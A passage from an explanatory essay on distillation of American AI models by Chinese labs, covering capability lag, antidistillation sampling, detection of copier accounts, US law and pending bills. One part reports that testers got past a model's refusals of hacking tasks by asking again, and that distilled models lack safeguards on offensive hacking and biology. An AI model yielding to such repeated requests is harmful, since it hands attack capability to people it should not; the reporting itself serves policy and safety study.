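Followers could stay close behind either by copying answers or by working things out for themselves, so a short lag doesn't show which they did. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of o1. Knowing that something works makes it much easier to reproduce, and ideas also spread as researchers read papers, change employers and gossip. Chips affect the lag too, but they don't determine it on their own. Amazon faces no American export controls, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far as Kimi.

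A long lag wouldn't refute the argument, since a company with excellent copied data might still lack the computing power to use it quickly.

The measurements may also understate the lag. The longer lag on private benchmarks fits Epoch AI's suspicion that distilled models do best on popular tests, though ordinary tuning to public tests would produce the same pattern. The measurements cover only released models, and Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

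The lag is also hard to use in making policy. In the forum thread on K3.1 Pro, Abu Baker argued that the American lead is comfortable enough for the leading companies to slow down for, say, a month. This assumes that the followers' speed does not depend on the leaders'. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and US-derived ones, which come from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources.

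Suppose the leaders stop improving while a follower is four months behind. If the follower relies entirely on its own research and keeps up its pace, it catches up after four months and then moves ahead. If it relies entirely on copying, it can catch up but then has nothing better to copy. The measured lag at the start is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the follower depends on copying. Real companies fall somewhere between the two, and nobody has published a good estimate of where. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly matters a good deal and is comparatively easy to fix.

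### Dangerous abilities and missing safeguards

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both warn that distilled copies are likely to lack the originals' safeguards. This prediction is plausible because a developer collecting millions of coding answers has little reason to collect refusals too.

Tests of finished models are consistent with this. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

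Z.ai is among the companies that the American agencies accuse, and they say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. But we can't tell from these results how much GLM-5.2 learned from American answers and how much Z.ai taught it by other means. The lack of refusals is also partly Z.ai's choice, because a developer can add restraint to a copy, and can even use the teacher to do it. For example, Anthropic thinks DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

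GLM-5.3's abilities are useful to an attacker, wherever they came from. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the model security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

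## Enforcing terms of service and restricting access

A company can try to stop others copying its model through its terms of service and by refusing to sell in some places. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. Anthropic denies commercial access to customers in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. A Chinese laboratory that buys access through a proxy service may never have accepted the provider's terms, because the reseller accepted them instead, perhaps under a false name. A provider that works out who is behind the traffic can sue, though it would struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. It can also close the account immediately, but Anthropic describes networks that replace each banned account with a new one. These networks spread their requests across Anthropic's API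 and third-party cloud platforms, and mix the copier's prompts with those of unrelated customers.

In practice, then, the terms mostly serve as grounds for cutting people off. The harder task is deciding whom to cut off.

### Finding and blocking copiers

Anthropic says it has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also looks for patterns in traffic. A request for a careful data analysis with the reasoning shown is ordinary on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are a strong sign of copying. Anthropic shares what it learns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, which matters because a campaign spread over several companies can look small to each of them.

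Copiers are hard to tell from honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum lists ways of drawing out a model's reasoning, such as asking it to work through a hard science problem or to explain how it grades an answer, and concedes that people do all of them for benign reasons. A stricter filter will catch more copiers but also more honest customers. Anthropic does not say how often its filters miss copiers or flag honest customers.

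Providers can also hide or summarise a model's full reasoning trace, as companies that sell reasoning models usually do. Jiang's small experiment suggests that this protects mathematics much better than coding. Coding was among the main things that Moonshot and MiniMax wanted from Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden traces. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation in September 2026. Without the full trace, honest users can no longer check the model's working.

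At first these defences deterred few people. Anthropic described them in February 2026, but the largest campaign so far, which it attributes to Alibaba, began in April. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, up from 3.4 million in February, though some of that rise may reflect better detection.

### Making the answers worse teachers

A model could write its reasoning in a way that makes poor training material, instead of hiding the reasoning. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. At most points in a text, a language model has several acceptable next tokens. The method shifts the choice towards tokens that would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

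The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in model with parameters θ. It also chooses a set of test problems and measures the stand-in's error on them, ℓ(θ). Training the stand-in on a token v moves its parameters in the direction that makes v more likely. The effect of a small step of this kind on the error is proportional to

Δ(v) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ log p_θ(v | prompt, earlier tokens)

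If Δ(v) is positive, learning from v makes the stand-in worse. At the usual temperature of 1, the teacher draws its next token from

p_new(v) ∝ p_teacher(v | prompt, earlier tokens) · exp(λ Δ(v))

where λ controls the strength of the effect. With λ at zero, the teacher writes as it normally would.

Calculating Δ separately for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 would be far too slow. The researchers found a shortcut, because the same product also measures how fast log p_θ(v) changes as the parameters move along ∇ℓ(θ), the direction that increases the error. So the provider makes a slightly damaged copy of the stand-in in advance, with parameters θ + ε∇ℓ(θ), and runs the two side by side:

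Δ(v) ≈ [log p_{θ+ε∇ℓ}(v) − log p_θ(v)] / ε

Running the damaged and healthy copies once each gives the value for every token in the vocabulary. The teacher then favours tokens that the damaged copy gives a higher probability than the healthy copy does.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance, "then" 30% and all other tokens 10% combined, and that λΔ is 1 for "then" and 0 for the rest. The weight of "then" is multiplied by e, about 2.7, so its chance rises to 54% while the chance of "so" falls to 40%. If a nonsensical token with a 1 in 10,000 chance also got this boost, its chance would rise to only about 2 in 10,000, so a moderate λ can leave the text readable.

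The researchers tested this on small models. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the stand-in was another Qwen model. The student they trained was a Llama model, so the protection had to work on a different model family. On mathematics problems, the student learned much less from the altered traces than from traces made more random by raising the temperature, even when both changes lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount.

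The method makes the teacher somewhat less accurate, and the loss grows as λ rises. Each token also takes two extra runs of the stand-in. If the provider alters everyone's answers, these drawbacks affect honest users as well as copiers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers, but then a wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers without knowing it. The agencies add that Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures.

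The protection might also fade if the copier trained the student further. That would be a serious weakness against the largest copiers, which follow fine-tuning with extensive reinforcement learning.

### What the law covers

American law gives providers less help against distillation than calling it "theft" implies. Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the possible legal claims in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a July commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, and finds most of them weak.

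Copyright may protect a model's code, but a distiller never receives the code, and the answers have no human author unless a person contributed enough to them. Patent law is also a poor fit because imitating a model's behaviour does not by itself copy a patented implementation, and the leading companies haven't claimed that it does. Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and it is hard to argue that a company does so with answers that anyone with an account can get. The nearest precedent Sokhansanj finds is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass scraping of insurance quotes. That case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, and the distillation cases involve neither.

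Sokhansanj thinks the trade secret claim would be different if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but saw no evidence in July that they had. OpenAI's September accusation concerns an attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning. If such an attempt succeeded, having hidden the reasoning might help the provider in court, because the provider could cite this as an effort to keep it secret.

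The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose did not exceed his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who trains a rival model on answers from an ordinary account breaks the contract but generally does not commit computer fraud.

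A distiller who returns under a false identity after a ban could face a charge similar to those in *United States v. Cuomo*, which Sokhansanj cites. In that case, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Closing an account may therefore have some legal value even if the distiller opens another the next day.

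Weight theft fits existing law much better than distillation does. An outsider who breaks into a company's servers has plainly accessed them without authorisation, and a closely guarded file of weights fits the definition of a trade secret well. An employee who was allowed to open the file and then copied it might escape the hacking statute because of *Van Buren*, but trade secret law would still apply. However, a foreign thief may be as hard for an American court to reach as a foreign distiller.

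### What Washington has done

In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, identifies it as NSTM-4 and reports that it treats foreign distillation as a national security threat. Although a memorandum can direct policy, it cannot create a new crime. Sokhansanj writes that the White House wants AI companies and the government to share more information about distillation. Competing companies need some antitrust protection to do this, and the existing exemption for cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

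Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the House on 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's page on the bill (2026). The bill was still not law on 15 November, when a student journal article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), urged Congress to pass it.

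*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate, describes a bill that would have federal agencies identify foreign entities that illicitly access American models to build or improve their own. Those entities would face export controls and sanctions, and the Commerce Department would share information about the threat with model owners. CBO estimates that the work would take five full-time employees and cost $35 million up to 2031. It expects that "very few additional people and entities would be affected".

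Hansen concedes that companies under sanctions could keep opening new accounts, but thinks the bill would give American developers time to test their models. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. They could hurt a large company with foreign customers and suppliers, even if they didn't stop it from opening more proxy accounts.

The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI has no legal force. It recommends that companies watch for abnormal accounts and prompts, compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access, and alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Altering answers is the bolder proposal, since Anthropic had already described much the same detection and sharing in February.

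A newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance for companies on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. One of the bill's sponsors, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson, without giving a source, that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5–10% of the spending. His figure implies a ten- to twentyfold saving, more than Epoch AI's rough guess for computing power alone.

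### What had changed by December 2026

The best evidence that the crackdown has had an effect comes from people close to the Chinese companies. In late November, Reuters reported that Z.AI had not released its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, on schedule. The story, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites one source who said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. According to Constantin, a person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

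These delays are easy to confuse with the effects of a new American chip rule. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Reuters account of Z.AI makes it possible to roughly separate the two causes. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The safeguards partly explain this delay of perhaps a month, and the chip rule probably had little to do with it because the rule came so late in November. The rule could cause a longer delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but that is a forecast.

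Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. It is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented computers abroad, whereas Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. Nobody has quantified how much the distillation safeguards alone slowed Moonshot.

These accounts rest on a few anonymous sources, and a company behind schedule has some reason to blame foreign restrictions. But they fit with a change in which companies' models are being distilled. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, citing people with direct knowledge, reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened access. Reuters' source said that Moonshot had begun distilling models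 from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes.

The safeguards do seem to have made Claude and GPT harder to copy, since these developers would otherwise have had less reason to switch. But any one company can achieve only so much, because copiers can turn to whichever strong model is easiest to access. If Google and Meta tightened access as well, copiers would have to settle for weaker teachers or spend more to use the best ones. Sharing information would help limit this switching only if every leading provider acted on it.

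The measured lag does not yet show an effect from the crackdown. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at launch than K3 had been. A slowdown in collecting answers would take some months to affect finished models, so it is too early to say the crackdown has failed to widen the gap.

### Who else the rules would catch

Nathan Lambert and others object that broad rules against distillation would harm legitimate work, including the small open models that academics and start-ups build with help from larger ones. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Even the companies that complain about distillation may practise it. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

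Sokhansanj also argues that it would be unfair for Congress to give the leading companies a property right in their models' answers, because they trained those models on other people's writing, open-source software and published research. With that right, they could go on learning from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them, which would concentrate power in a few companies. Johnson notes that media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies, alleging that the companies used their work without permission.

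A strong objection to rules based on terms of service is that companies write the terms and can change them whenever they like. 何 reports that critics of the House bill think it relies too heavily on breaches of these terms. They would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities before sanctions apply. This seems sensible. A university group that trained a small model on answers bought in its own name might break its contract, but it would not face federal sanctions. The campaigns that Anthropic describes would still be covered, because they used fraudulent accounts. The narrower rule would not cover a developer who copied openly through a legitimate account, but the provider could close that account itself.

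The critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each company it names under the bill. The September advisory's list for R1 contains impossible dates, which shows why such a summary would be useful.

Sokhansanj wants the government to study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities before it considers stronger measures. Hansen answers that in a fast-moving race, a timely response may matter more than a perfect one. Congress doesn't need to settle this dispute to act against fraudulent accounts, since account fraud is worth stopping however much the copiers gain from it. The dispute matters more for restrictions that affect honest developers, and there is still little evidence that copying makes a large difference.

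Even a bill aimed only at foreign companies could affect American researchers. CBO says H.R. 8283 would prohibit some currently legal transactions with sanctioned parties. Many researchers build on Alibaba's Qwen models, so if Alibaba were sanctioned, they would need to know whether downloading its free weights counted as a transaction.
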